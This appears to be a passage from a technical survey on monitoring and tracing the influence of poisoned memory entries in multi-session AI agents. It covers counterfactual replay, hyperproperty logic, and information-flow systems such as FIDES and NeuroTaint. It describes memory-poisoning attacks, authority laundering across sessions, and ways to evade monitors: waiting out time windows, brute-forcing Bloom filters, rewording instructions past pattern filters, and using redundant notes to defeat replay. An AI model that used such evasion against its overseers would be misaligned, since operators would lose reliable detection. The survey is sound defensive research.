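If the identifiers are random, compression hardly shrinks the first row, because the counting argument gives a minimum of about 2.1 GB. The figures exclude session names, timestamps and the index that makes a table quick to search. Adding a 32-byte session name to each entry, as Written does, doubles the first row to 4.7 GB.

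Even that fits in an ordinary server's memory. The bigger problem is that the table grows every year, and the monitor must also save it somewhere that survives a crash.

Hashing replaces each identifier with a short number computed from it. HashMon, a variant of MonPoly that Basin and colleagues describe, does this automatically for long strings, and it cut memory use by a third in a test on Amazon reviews. Two identifiers can share a hash, but with 8-byte hashes the chance that any two among 73 million entries do is about 1 in 7,000. Numbering entries consecutively saves much more memory, because a single counter then records which entries exist, and one bit per entry can record a yes-or-no fact such as whether the entry came from an untrusted page.

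### When a Bloom filter's errors matter

A Bloom filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an identifier, a program computes several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an identifier, the program checks the same positions. If any of those bits is 0, the identifier is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is, but other identifiers may have set those bits. Limiting false positives to 1% takes seven positions per identifier and about 9.6 bits per entry, however long the identifiers are.

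A filter can therefore report an absent identifier as present, but it never reports a present one as absent. Suppose the filter holds the identifiers of entries that came from untrusted pages, and the rule forbids retrieving those entries. Each harmless entry has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as untrusted, so retrieving a million different harmless entries would cause about 10,000 false alarms.

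If the filter holds approved entries and the rule forbids retrieving anything else, the same error hides violations, because about 1% of unapproved entries look approved. These entries look approved every time, so repeating the check does not help. An attacker who knew how the filter computes its positions and could choose an entry's identifier would need to try only about 100 identifiers to find one that passes.

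An author can predict the effect by counting the NOTs that apply to the table in the violation formula. An even number means false alarms, and an odd number means hidden violations. In V5, one NOT applies to "permit" and two apply to "revoke", so a false permission would hide a violation and a false revocation would raise a false alarm.

An ordinary Bloom filter also cannot remove an identifier, because clearing its bits might remove others, so it suits ONCE better than SINCE. It cannot list its contents or return related data either, so a monitor that replaced Written with a filter could no longer identify the session that wrote the entry.

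### Time windows

With a time window, the monitor discards facts once they are too old to affect the result. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (Sakizloglou, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2020) computes the cut-off age from the formula. For SINCE with an upper time limit, the cut-off is the limit plus the larger of its two parts' cut-offs. For AND, it is the larger of the two parts' cut-offs. V2 with a 30-day limit on each ONCE therefore has a cut-off of 60 days.

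They tested this on a hospital's log of 1,049 sepsis patients, with a rule about how soon antibiotics must follow triage, and on synthetic logs with more patients over the same period. Peak memory was as follows:

| Log | Without pruning | With pruning | MonPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 MB | 29 MB | 20 MB |
| About 10 times as dense | 174 MB | 30 MB | 31 MB |
| About 100 times as dense | 1,544 MB | 33 MB | 165 MB |

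Pruning kept memory almost constant as the log became denser. The comparison with MonPoly is rougher, because the rule concerns graph patterns, which MonPoly was not built to match.

If V2 has a time window, the monitor misses any violation in which the attacker waits longer than the window. If an operator discovers a new kind of attack in June and writes a rule for it, the monitor also cannot apply that rule to facts it discarded in March. Sakizloglou and colleagues suggest leaving pruning off when queries change often.

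Sometimes a monitor can store just the latest value for each item and needs no window. Hallé (2017), in *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing*, describes an auction in which every bid must be higher than the last one for the same item. Comparing all pairs of bids is impossible in practice if any amount of time may separate them, but storing the last price for each item is enough. A monitor could likewise store each entry's current owner, although it could not then tell who owned the entry previously.

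### Forgetting deleted entries

Once the store has deleted an entry, no later session should be able to retrieve it, so the monitor could forget it too. V2 would then use "(NOT delete(m)) SINCE write(q, m)" instead of "ONCE write(q, m)", and Written would contain only entries that are still in the store. If each of the 1,000 tenants keeps at most 500 entries, their identifiers take at most 16 MB, however long the monitor runs.

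A monitor that forgets each entry when the store deletes it loses part of the history. Suppose the agent summarises m1 as m2 and then deletes m1. The content of m1 may survive in m2, but the monitor can no longer trace the cross-tenant read back to session 1. The monitor could instead keep its record of each entry until the store has also deleted all of the entry's descendants. But if the agent rewrites its summary every night, the latest summary always descends from the earlier ones, so the monitor's records would grow indefinitely. Keeping only the first ancestor of each entry would preserve the origin but lose the steps in between.

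The law may also require a monitor to delete data it has stored. Basin and colleagues report using MonPoly to check compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. In an earlier project with Nokia, one policy required that data be deleted from all the appropriate systems after a request. A monitor could be one of those systems if the identifiers in its tables can be traced to a person.

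It may seem that a monitor has to remember deleted entries in order to check that the agent never retrieves one. But it can keep the existing entries and flag the retrieval of anything else:

```
retrieve(s, m)
     AND NOT (EXISTS q. ((NOT delete(m)) SINCE write(q, m)))
```

This formula also matches entries that no session ever wrote, which an operator would want to know about anyway.

The conflict over evidence is harder to resolve. An operator needs the monitor's records to show which session wrote an entry and which sessions used it, but those records may be part of what the user asked the operator to delete. One compromise is to keep random identifiers but no content for a fixed period, though this does not help if another table still links the identifiers to people.

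### Storing the owner with the entry

The harness can also attach the facts that a rule needs to the entry itself. If each entry carries the name of the session that wrote it, the event can become retrieve(s, m, q), and V2 no longer needs Written:

```
read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
     AND ((NOT end(s)) SINCE (retrieve(s, m, q) AND NOT q = s))
```

Only Loaded remains, and it covers only the sessions now running. If 500 running sessions have each retrieved 20 entries, Loaded has 10,000 rows, which take just under 1 MB at 96 bytes a row. Putting an owner's name on each entry would similarly reduce what the monitor must remember for V4. Without it, the monitor has to remember every record that every session has read.

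The information is now in the memory store, as a label that takes up 32 bytes per entry. One advantage of keeping it there is that the label disappears when the store deletes the entry. The label also survives a restart of the monitor.

However, the monitor now depends on the store's labels. Anyone who can change a label can hide a violation, whereas a monitor with its own copy of Written would detect the mismatch. Labels also cover only facts that someone chose to record in advance, so a new rule may need labels that old entries lack. An entry that combines data from several owners needs more than one name, a problem handled by the label systems discussed later.

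This is probably the best of the three methods for an operator with settled rules and a well-protected store, because it needs little memory and imposes no time limit that an attacker could wait out.

### How fast are current monitors?

The fastest results are for rules without variables. Demir and Ulus checked 30 such rules, all with time limits, over a trace of one million steps. Their monitor took 0.80 seconds when the trace was in JSON and 0.71 seconds when it was in a compact binary format. The monitor is fast partly because it evaluates a subformula only once when several rules share it.

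Rules with variables take longer. Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, compared the monitor of that name with DejaVu on logs of about a million messages. These are the average times per message:

| Rules | Reelay | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|
| With variables, no time limits | 1 to 15 microseconds | 4 to 37 microseconds |
| With variables and time limits | 5 to 7 microseconds | 8 to 99 microseconds; two of six tests did not finish |

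A monitor is unlikely to be too slow for an agent's memory. In the illustration, the tenants write 200,000 entries a day, or about 2.3 a second. Even with 100 events for every write, a monitor that needed 15 microseconds per event would be busy only about 0.35% of the time. However, the benchmarks cover activities such as file access and locking, and their logs are much shorter than a year of agent events. Both tools also store their tables as binary decision diagrams, and Basin and colleagues warn that the time and memory these use may be unpredictable.

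Larger logs can be divided among many machines. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked access policies against two years of logs from about 35,000 computers, containing 26 billion events. They split the log into 10,000 slices and ran MonPoly on 1,000 computers, which took between 2 and 12 hours. For V2, the log could be sliced by memory entry. All writes and retrievals of an entry would go to the same machine, and every machine would receive the cross-tenant reads, since a read event does not name an entry. Each machine would then hold only its own part of Written.

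## Can a monitor establish that a memory entry caused a later read?

The rule "no memory entry later causes a cross-tenant read" depends on what "causes" means. The word has at least three readings:

- Precedence: the session retrieved the entry before it made the read.
- Data flow: the agent copied something from the entry into its request, such as the name of a record.
- Dependence: the agent would not have made the read without the entry.

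In session 3 of the running example, the agent retrieves summary m2 and then reads tenant B's record r9 while working for tenant A. Suppose m2 names r9 and the agent had no other reason to open it. Then m2 is a cause on all three readings, but small changes to the story separate them:

| Version of session 3 | Precedence | Data flow | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| m2 is about date formats, and the user asks for r9 | Yes | No | No |
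| The agent copies "r9" from m2, but would otherwise have found it in a file the user attached | Yes | Yes | No |
| m2 says only "open linked records without asking", and the attached file supplies the name r9 | Yes | No | Yes |

The last version resembles an experiment in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026). The researchers planted fake company policy documents in a memory shared by three agents to make the agents put customer or patient identifiers in reports where policy forbade them. Ten of the documents never named the identifier, so the agents had nothing to copy. These ten still raised the share of queries that produced a violation by 50 percentage points on average.

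A monitor can decide precedence from the trace, as V2 does. Checking data flow requires tracking where data came from, which the next section covers. Dependence is harder to check because the trace doesn't show what would have happened without the entry.

### Why dependence involves more than one trace

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system by the set T of all traces it can produce. A trace property P is a set of allowed traces, and a hyperproperty H is a set of allowed systems, which makes it a set of sets of traces:

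```
T satisfies the trace property P   if  T ⊆ P
T satisfies the hyperproperty H    if  T ∈ H
```

Access control is a trace property because a monitor can compare each operation with the requester's rights. A limit on the mean response time over all executions is a hyperproperty because a slow execution can be acceptable if the others were fast enough.

Dependence is also a hyperproperty. Two agents could both produce the six events of the running example, even if one opens r9 whenever somebody asks about deliveries, whatever is in its memory, and the other opens r9 only because of m2. The entry caused the read only in the second agent, but the traces are identical, so a monitor whose input is only this trace can't give the right answer for both.

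A rule can span sessions without being a hyperproperty. V2, for example, covers many sessions that all belong to one trace. Checking whether a later read depended on a memory entry requires a second trace that shows what the agent would have done without the entry.

Noninterference, the classic hyperproperty in computer security, requires that removing the commands of high-clearance users would not change what low-clearance users observe. Whether a trace is acceptable therefore depends on whether the system can also produce a trace without those commands in which low-clearance users observe the same things. For an agent's memory, the retrieved entries correspond to the commands, and the cross-tenant reads correspond to the observations.

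### Two attempts in HyperLTL

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all traces" and "there exists a trace" to LTL. Two of their security policies suggest ways to write the memory rule:

```
H1:  for every trace π there exists a trace π′ such that always
     (π′ has no retrieval AND π and π′ make the same cross-tenant reads)

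H2:  for all traces π and π′,
     π and π′ make the same cross-tenant reads
     for as long as users make the same requests in both
```

H1 follows noninference, a version of noninterference, and H2 follows observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to users with low clearance.

Neither formula captures dependence when the agent behaves randomly. H1 is too weak because it requires only that a matching trace be possible. If the agent opens r9 in 90% of traces with m2 and 1% of traces without it, a matching trace exists and H1 can hold. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that restricts only which outputs are possible. But if it chooses among the three with equal probability, its output matches the secret two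 times out of three.

H2 is too strict because it can fail even when memory has no effect. An LLM usually samples its words from a probability distribution, so two traces with the same requests and the same memory can contain different reads. To capture dependence, a rule has to compare how often the read happens with and without the entry. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work.

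### What a finite set of traces can settle

A monitor for a hyperproperty receives a finite set of finite traces. The set can grow when existing traces get longer or new ones arrive. An operator can obtain many traces by treating each session, together with its starting memory, as a separate trace. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) studied which rules a monitor can decide from such a set when there is no limit on the number of traces.

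| Quantifiers | Can the set refute the rule? | Can the set confirm the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Only "for all", as in H2 | Often | No, unless the rule is trivially true |
| Only "there exists" | No, unless the rule is impossible to satisfy | Often |
| "For all … there exists", as in H1 | Rarely | Rarely |

Two traces can refute H2 if users made the same requests in both but only one contains the read. The monitor may need a lot of memory to find such a pair, because it has to store the reads that followed each distinct series of requests. No number of traces can confirm H2, because the next one might conflict with an earlier one.

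H1 is worse, as a theorem by Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, shows. It concerns rules of the form "for every π there exists π′ such that always F", where F compares the two traces at the same position. A rule like this is non-monitorable exactly when F has two features:

- F is not reflexive, which means that some event does not satisfy F when paired with itself.
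- F is serial, which means that every event has some possible partner that satisfies F.

H1 has both. A retrieval cannot be its own partner because π′ must contain no retrievals, but every event has a partner that makes the same reads and retrieves nothing. (The theorem assumes a fixed list of yes-or-no statements, so it applies to H1 with a fixed list of entries and records.)

A monitor can never reach a verdict on H1, because any finite set of observed traces is consistent with H1 holding and with H1 failing. If the system can produce every conceivable trace, then each trace has a match and H1 holds. If every trace will contain a retrieval at some later position, then no trace can serve as π′ and H1 fails. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson and Niessen, 2025) describes the same difficulty for software testing, where a tester needs both a trace and a proof that no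 other trace matches it.

A monitor can decide H1 if the set of traces is fixed in advance, but the verdict then covers only those traces. Stucki and colleagues instead use knowledge of the program. In one of their examples, a function takes two numbers and ignores the second, which breaks a rule that every input must be able to affect the output. A monitor that only observes executions can't establish this, because some execution it hasn't seen might show that the second number matters. If the monitor can also analyse the code, two executions that differ only in the second number are enough to show that the function breaks the rule. This could work for the harness, but analysing an LLM this way is impractical.

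The operator of an agent can instead produce the missing trace. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) develops the theory for rules that combine observed traces with generated ones. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that if at most two traces are always enough to expose a violation of a hyperproperty, the hyperproperty is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. A conventional monitor could therefore check H2 by reading the events of both copies as one trace.

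### Replaying the agent without an entry

In a replay, the operator restarts the agent from a saved state, removes an entry and checks whether the read still happens. *The Misattribution Gap* describes a procedure of this kind, Counterfactual Composition Testing (CCT), which works as follows:

1. Run the agents several times with the full memory, and take a majority vote on whether the harm occurs. If it does not, stop without a finding.
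2. Sort the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first entry, run the agents several times again and take another vote. If the harm has disappeared, report that entry. Otherwise put it back and try the next one.

The researchers tested CCT on 25 scenarios with a planted document and 14 without. The harm recurred in 24 of the 25, and CCT identified the planted document in 21 of those. It raised no false alarms in the 14 harmless scenarios, but a procedure with a true false-alarm rate of 19% would have a 5% chance of the same result.

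In the other three scenarios, the model kept writing patient identifiers after the planted document was gone, because medical vocabulary in earlier outputs led it to do so. *The Misattribution Gap* attributes these misses to the model, not to CCT. They may not be errors, because if the agents would have disclosed the identifiers without the document, it was not a cause in the sense of dependence.

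Methods that only read the log did much worse. The researchers applied three of them to 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm. One attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another attributed it to the model in 32 and to the memory in 32, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. We should expect such results if a log looks the same whether the model or the memory is at fault.

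In a replay across sessions, the result depends on when the operator removes the entry. If the operator deletes m1 just before session 3, the agent still retrieves m2 and reads r9, so m1 looks harmless. To test m1, the operator has to rerun session 2 without it, so that the agent writes a new summary. This requires a copy of the memory from before session 2 and a replay of every session since then that could have passed on m1's content.

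### How many replays are enough?

An agent may behave differently in two replays even if nothing has changed. *ConMem* (2026), which compares a model's answers with and without a memory, warns that outputs can vary for reasons unrelated to the memory. Suppose m2 has no effect and the agent reads r9 in 20% of replays either way. If the operator runs one replay with m2 and one without, the read has a 16% chance of occurring only in the replay with m2. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore repeats the replays and compares the distributions of outcomes.

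Suppose an operator replays session 3 forty times, 20 times with m2 and 20 times without it. The read occurs in 9 of the replays with m2 and in none of the others. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if m2 made no difference. In that case, the nine reads could have fallen in any nine of the forty replays with equal probability, so the chance that all nine had m2 is:

```
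p  =  (20 choose 9) / (40 choose 9)
   =  167,960 / 273,438,880
   ≈  0.0006
```

This is strong evidence that m2 makes the read more likely. If the operator had tested many entries, one might have produced a low p by luck. Multiplying p by the number of entries tested would correct for this, and the corrected p would stay below 0.05 for up to 81 entries.

CCT would often have missed this effect. Its first step confirms a harm only if it occurs in a majority of runs, but the read occurred in only 45% of the replays with m2. If that is the true rate, a vote over five runs would confirm the harm only about 41% of the time. Majority voting works well when an entry nearly always causes harm, but it will often miss an entry that causes harm in a substantial minority of sessions.

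The test also can't establish that m2 caused the original read. The read occurred in none of the 20 replays without m2, but its true rate without m2 could still plausibly be as high as 14%. In 100 sessions like this one, the agent would make the read in 45 with m2 and in up to 14 without it. At least 31 of the 45 reads would then depend on m2, but the operator couldn't tell whether the logged read was one of them.

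### Limits of replay

Removing one entry at a time fails to identify a cause when either of two entries is enough to trigger the read. If m2 and another note, m5, both point to r9, the agent reads r9 whichever one the operator removes, and CCT reports no cause. An attacker could arrange this. *The Misattribution Gap* acknowledges that a search through combinations of entries may have to consider every subset of the memory. A memory of 20 entries has more than a million subsets.

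Shah's method divides the credit among interacting steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over the possible orders of adding the steps. In a synthetic test, two interacting steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step scored about 0. These scores would implicate both m2 and m5. However, two entries get equal shares whether each is sufficient alone or they are harmful only together, so an operator needs further tests to learn whether deleting one of them would help. *ReplayLens* (2026) mentions a method that compares an entry on its own with the same entry in the full memory, which could help distinguish the two cases.

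The rule about memory only requires the operator to find out whether some entry caused the read, not which one. Removing all the retrieved entries at once is usually enough. If the reads stop, something in memory was responsible, even if m2 and m5 were each sufficient on their own. Al-Tawaha and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having the same model answer each request with and without memory. The comparison can still fail if entries cancel out, for example when m2 makes the read more likely and another note makes it less likely.

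The harness cannot replay some sessions faithfully. An agent may have sent an email or changed a database, and repeating those actions would do further harm. The harness can return recorded results instead, but it has them only for the calls the agent originally made. Without m2, the agent may search for something else, and somebody then has to simulate the result. *DriftGuard* (2026), which compares pairs of continuations with one memory neutralised, explicitly assumes faithful replay. The cross-tenant read is easier to handle because the replay can stop when the agent requests r9, before the harness opens the record.

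Replay also takes a lot of compute and time. Testing 20 entries with 20 replays each, plus 20 replays with the full memory, takes 420 replays. At two minutes each, they would take 14 hours one after another, so an operator cannot run them all before every read. *DriftGuard* runs its replays offline and uses the results to build a model that needs less compute and estimates an entry's effect before the agent acts. This estimate is a prediction of dependence, and it may be wrong for entries unlike those in the earlier replays.

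### What a rule about one trace can replace

A rule about a single trace can safely replace the causal rule if it catches every case of dependence, even if it also flags harmless reads. V2 does this if we assume that an entry can influence a session only through a logged retrieval. If a session has retrieved nothing from other sessions, then none of their entries can have caused its reads. So if V2 never matches, no entry from another session has caused a cross-tenant read.

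This assumption fails if the prompt contains unlogged notes, or if a memory entry influences a later read by a route outside the memory. For example, in session 2 the agent might follow m1 and email the user a suggestion to look at r9. If the user then asks for r9 in session 3, the read depends on m1, but V2 does not match because the agent has retrieved nothing from memory in that session.

A V2 match does not show that a memory entry caused the later read, because V2 also matches when the retrieved note is unrelated. A rule based on copied data would raise fewer alarms, but it would miss the note that says only "open linked records without asking". It could therefore safely replace V2 only if it also tracked influence that involves no copying.

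V2 takes little enough computation to check at every read, and the operator can later replay the flagged sessions to find out which reads probably depended on memory. If the replays show no difference, that is weak evidence that the entry didn't cause the read, especially after only a few replays. If an entry raises the chance of a read from 0% to 10%, 20 replays with the entry and 20 without it would still produce no reads about 12% of the time.

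An operator who needs a guarantee can change the system instead. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe secure multi-execution, which runs several copies of a program and replaces secret inputs with default values in some of them. An agent system could run a second copy of each session without any memory and accept cross-tenant requests only from that copy. Stored entries could not then directly influence those requests, however the model behaved. But every session would have to run twice, and the agent could no longer use its notes to find a record that the accountant is entitled to see.

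## How can the origin of data be tracked through memory?

V3 can distinguish a harmful read from a harmless one only if something fills its "influenced" table, which lists the memory entries that shaped each request. Information-flow control, a method from computer security, can fill this table. It attaches a label to each item of data, passes the labels on to the result whenever a program combines items, and checks them before sensitive operations.

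In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs go into each output. When an LLM reads ten notes and writes an eleventh, nobody can see which of the ten it used. The system must either assume that the LLM used all ten or estimate which ones mattered. Assuming all ten can support a proof because it covers every case, while estimating introduces an error rate that has to be measured.

### Labels, permitted flows and propagation

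Most labels describe either confidentiality (who may see the data) or integrity (whether its source is trustworthy). The labels are ordered, and data may not flow from a higher label to a lower one. Public data may enter a secret file, for example, but not the reverse. For integrity, "untrusted" is the higher label, so untrusted data may not enter anything reserved for trusted data. When a step combines several items, its output gets the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as high as each of them. The join of "public" and "secret" is "secret", and that of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted".

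*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these rules to agents in a system called FIDES. FIDES labels every message and tool result, gives the model's output the join of the labels in its context, and checks a policy before each sensitive call. For example, if the context contains a stranger's email, a policy can block the agent from sending mail outside the company. The check is ordinary code, so persuasive text cannot change its result. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet hostile instructions in tool results, FIDES with suitable policies stopped every attack. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in every design the paper compared, including FIDES.

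Costa and colleagues also formally characterise the properties this kind of tracking can enforce, which are safety properties combined with "explicit secrecy". Explicit secrecy covers data that passes directly from one step to the next, but not what an observer could infer from whether a call happens.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, in which an attacker can imitate any marker of origin. A trusted component outside the model must therefore attach and check the labels.

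### What happens to the label when a session ends

In session 1 of the running example, the agent reads a stranger's web page and writes note m1. If the harness keeps labels only in the running program, they disappear when the session ends, but m1 stays in the store. Session 2 then retrieves m1 as plain text, and a default determines whether it is treated as trusted. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version of FIDES in which a tool the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, so an unlabelled memory tool would return m1 as trusted.

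The next table follows a label that lists the sources behind each item.

| Moment | Labels end with the session | Labels stored with the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 writes m1 | page | page |
| Session 2 retrieves m1 | none | page, m1 |
| Session 2 writes m2 | none | page, m1 |
| Session 3 retrieves m2 | none | page, m1, m2 |
| Session 3 requests r9 | none | page, m1, m2 |

Without stored labels, "influenced" is empty at step 6 and V3 does not match. With them, the harness can add the rows (m1, 3, r9) and (m2, 3, r9), and V3 matches for both entries. V3 doesn't need the recursion in V6, because the harness has already collected the ancestors. The label also includes the web page, which the four event types left out, so a monitor can tell whether a note was copied from a stranger's page or dictated by the accountant.

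A system could recover part of this by labelling each entry with its own name on retrieval. It could then trace data in session 3 to m2, but not back to m1 or the page.

*The Misattribution Gap* measured the loss with its planted policy documents. In the session where the document arrived, FIDES blocked the attack in 99 of 101 informative cases. By the next session, the label had disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. The paper's remedy is to store the label "external" in the metadata of every uploaded document. On retrieval, the system removes any instructions in such documents about which data fields to include. This blocked 97.3% of attacks.

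The labels survived in all 55 demonstrations that checked them, and the remaining failures came from other parts of the design. The filter that removes instructions looks for fixed patterns of text, so an attacker could evade it by rewording the instructions. A summary of an external document is also labeled internal when it enters the store, so the remedy would label m1 correctly but not m2. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) calls cases like m2 "authority laundering", where a memory acquires authority that its source never had.

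### One label for the session or one for each item

To label m2, the system has to decide what m2 came from. The simplest approach is to assume it came from everything in session 2's context. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a web excerpt (untrusted and public). The join of these labels is "untrusted and secret". If every entry from the session gets that label, the agent can no longer use even the user's own preference where a policy bars untrusted or secret data.

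Labelling the whole session catches every flow if all the session's inputs are labelled correctly, but it flags far too much, and the excess grows from session to session. Suppose 10% of the entries in a store are untrusted, and each session retrieves five at random and writes a new one. Then 41% of the new entries will be labelled untrusted (1 − 0.9^5). If later sessions draw only on those new entries, 93% of what they write will be labelled untrusted.

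AgentKernel labels each memory entry separately. It splits the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memory entries, and finds the segments that support each one. It then searches for the lowest label that still supports the entry, allowing a small loss of usefulness. A preference can therefore stay trusted and public even if a web excerpt appeared in the same session.

This method can miss flows. If an attacker writes text that blurs the boundary between two segments, the system may assign an entry to the wrong source and omit the real one from its label. Zou and colleagues explicitly accept this risk, and their claim that an entry's label covers all its sources depends on correct segmentation. As a further safeguard, they limit which files and network addresses each tool can reach. These limits would not help with the accountant's agent, because it is allowed to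 access both tenants' records.

FIDES can also reduce over-labelling by putting a tool result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the content cannot affect any other decision and the context keeps its old label. This works for forwarding a document but not for a request such as "complete the tasks due today", which requires a model to read the list. In that case, FIDES sends a question to a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.

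Such a format offers little protection for notes like m2. The agent uses m2 to learn which record to open, so a suitable format would be "one record name". The answer "r9" fits this format and is all the attacker needs, so the answer must keep m2's label.

### NeuroTaint: estimating influence after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tracker that carries every possible origin forward. It does not determine which origins mattered until the agent makes a sensitive call. NeuroTaint records tool calls as nodes in a provenance graph, each with its session and labels. When the agent writes a memory entry, NeuroTaint saves the labels in the entry's metadata. It saves the whole graph to disk at the end of the session, and the next session loads it. Retrieving the entry restores its labels but raises no alarm.

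In one test case, the agent stores a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million, and days later it writes a report containing the same figure. NeuroTaint follows the restored label from the report back to the document in the earlier session. It then compares the source with the arguments of the sensitive call, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Exact marker. NeuroTaint adds a random code to the source text and looks for it in the arguments. This requires control over the text that the agent receives.
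2. Shared wording. It divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the shorter text, and counts a result of 0.15 or more as a match.
3. Shared meaning. It turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are. The threshold is 0.60 for ordinary content and a stricter 0.85 for content retrieved from memory.
4. Shared meaning in one part. It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one, so that a single planted paragraph does not disappear among pages of harmless text.

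If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint asks an LLM whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. The LLM predicts the result of this counterfactual replay without running it, and the confidence score is the LLM's own estimate. NeuroTaint considers replacing only one source at a time, so it may miss the influence of two notes when either alone would have been enough to cause the call.

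In the running example, the wording test should connect the name "r9" in the request to m2, although such a short name could also match by accident. The note that says only "open linked records without asking" leaves no text to match, so NeuroTaint would depend on the LLM's prediction.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contained a flow from a source to a sensitive call.

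| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Cai and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. FIDES did worse than a program that flagged all 400 scenarios, which would have an F1 score of 0.667. One reason is that FIDES can raise an alarm because a path exists from a source to a sensitive call, even if nothing from the source reached the call. That is reasonable for a system meant to block attacks, but it lowers precision here. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it to them. Without those four, its F1 score would be 0.58. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that tests only whether the agent acted unsafely,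 the two systems scored almost the same, with 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version.

NeuroTaint found all 60 flows that left an exact marker or shared wording, but only 75 of the 85 that required matching by meaning. Its recall was lowest on Mem0, a memory system, where it found 7 of 10 flows. With ten flows for each framework, that difference could be due to chance.

A scenario counts as a flow if its design calls for one, even if the agent never carries it out. When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Part of the fall came from attacks that the stronger model stopped before any data reached the sensitive call, so the figure understates the share of real flows NeuroTaint would catch.

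NeuroTaint audits traces after the agent has finished, adding about 0.25 seconds per run. It could identify m1 and m2 for an operator to delete, but it could not have stopped session 3 from reading r9.

### MemLineage: labels that an attacker cannot change unnoticed

A label stored with an entry is useful only if an attacker cannot rewrite it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) requires the writer of each entry to sign it with a private key. The signature covers the text, the trust level and the list of parent entries. MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each entry to an append-only log, so later changes leave evidence. These protections assume that the attacker has neither the private keys nor control of the host program.

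A valid signature on m2 proves only that the agent wrote m2, which does not help track where its data came from. MemLineage therefore also records a weight for each parent that estimates how strongly it influenced the new entry. A link is strong if its weight reaches a threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link from an external source to an entry is strong, the entry inherits the untrusted label. A gate then refuses sensitive calls that rely on that entry.

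The theorem doesn't show that the weights are right. They come from one of three methods: treating all retrieved entries equally, asking a second LLM, or reading the model's internal attention values. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights shrink with each further derivation:

```
weight of link K  =  0.9 × 0.7^(K − 1)
```

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 drops the untrusted label at the fifth link. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower for chains of five. Under this formula, even a threshold of 0.10 drops the label at the eighth link. An agent that rewrites its summary every night would reach that link in just over a week. Lowering the threshold to zero would preserve every chain, but every retrieved entry would count as a parent, which is nearly the same as labelling the whole session.

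In tests with scripted attacks and no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of memory attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo with a live model, in a deliberately vulnerable setup. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there were few cases and the scripted attacks did not adapt to the defence.

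*PerMIT* (2026) and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) offer machine-checked guarantees for agent memory. The checking rules out mistakes in the proofs, but it cannot confirm an estimate of which notes a model used.

### ActPlane: labels as monitor state

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks labels inside the operating system's kernel, the part that controls processes, files and network connections. A process that reads a file gains the file's labels and passes them on to whatever it writes. ActPlane stores each set of labels as a 64-bit number with one bit per label, and combines two sets with a bitwise OR, which can add labels but never remove them. For example, 0101 OR 0011 gives 0111.

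Each bit therefore stores the value of a ONCE formula, "data from this source may at some point have reached this object". With one bit per tenant, 1,000 tenants would need 125 bytes per entry. ActPlane keeps labels for the length of a session, so a cross-session monitor would have to save the labels with the entries.

Tracking at this level catches actions that bypass the agent's tools. Zheng and colleagues tested rules from coding projects on 190 traces, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for FIDES and two other systems that observe only tool calls or prompts. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts. An agent that stores its memory as files could also write a note with a script, which a tracker attached only to the memory tool would miss. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of an agent workload and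 up to 8.4% to that of a much heavier software build.

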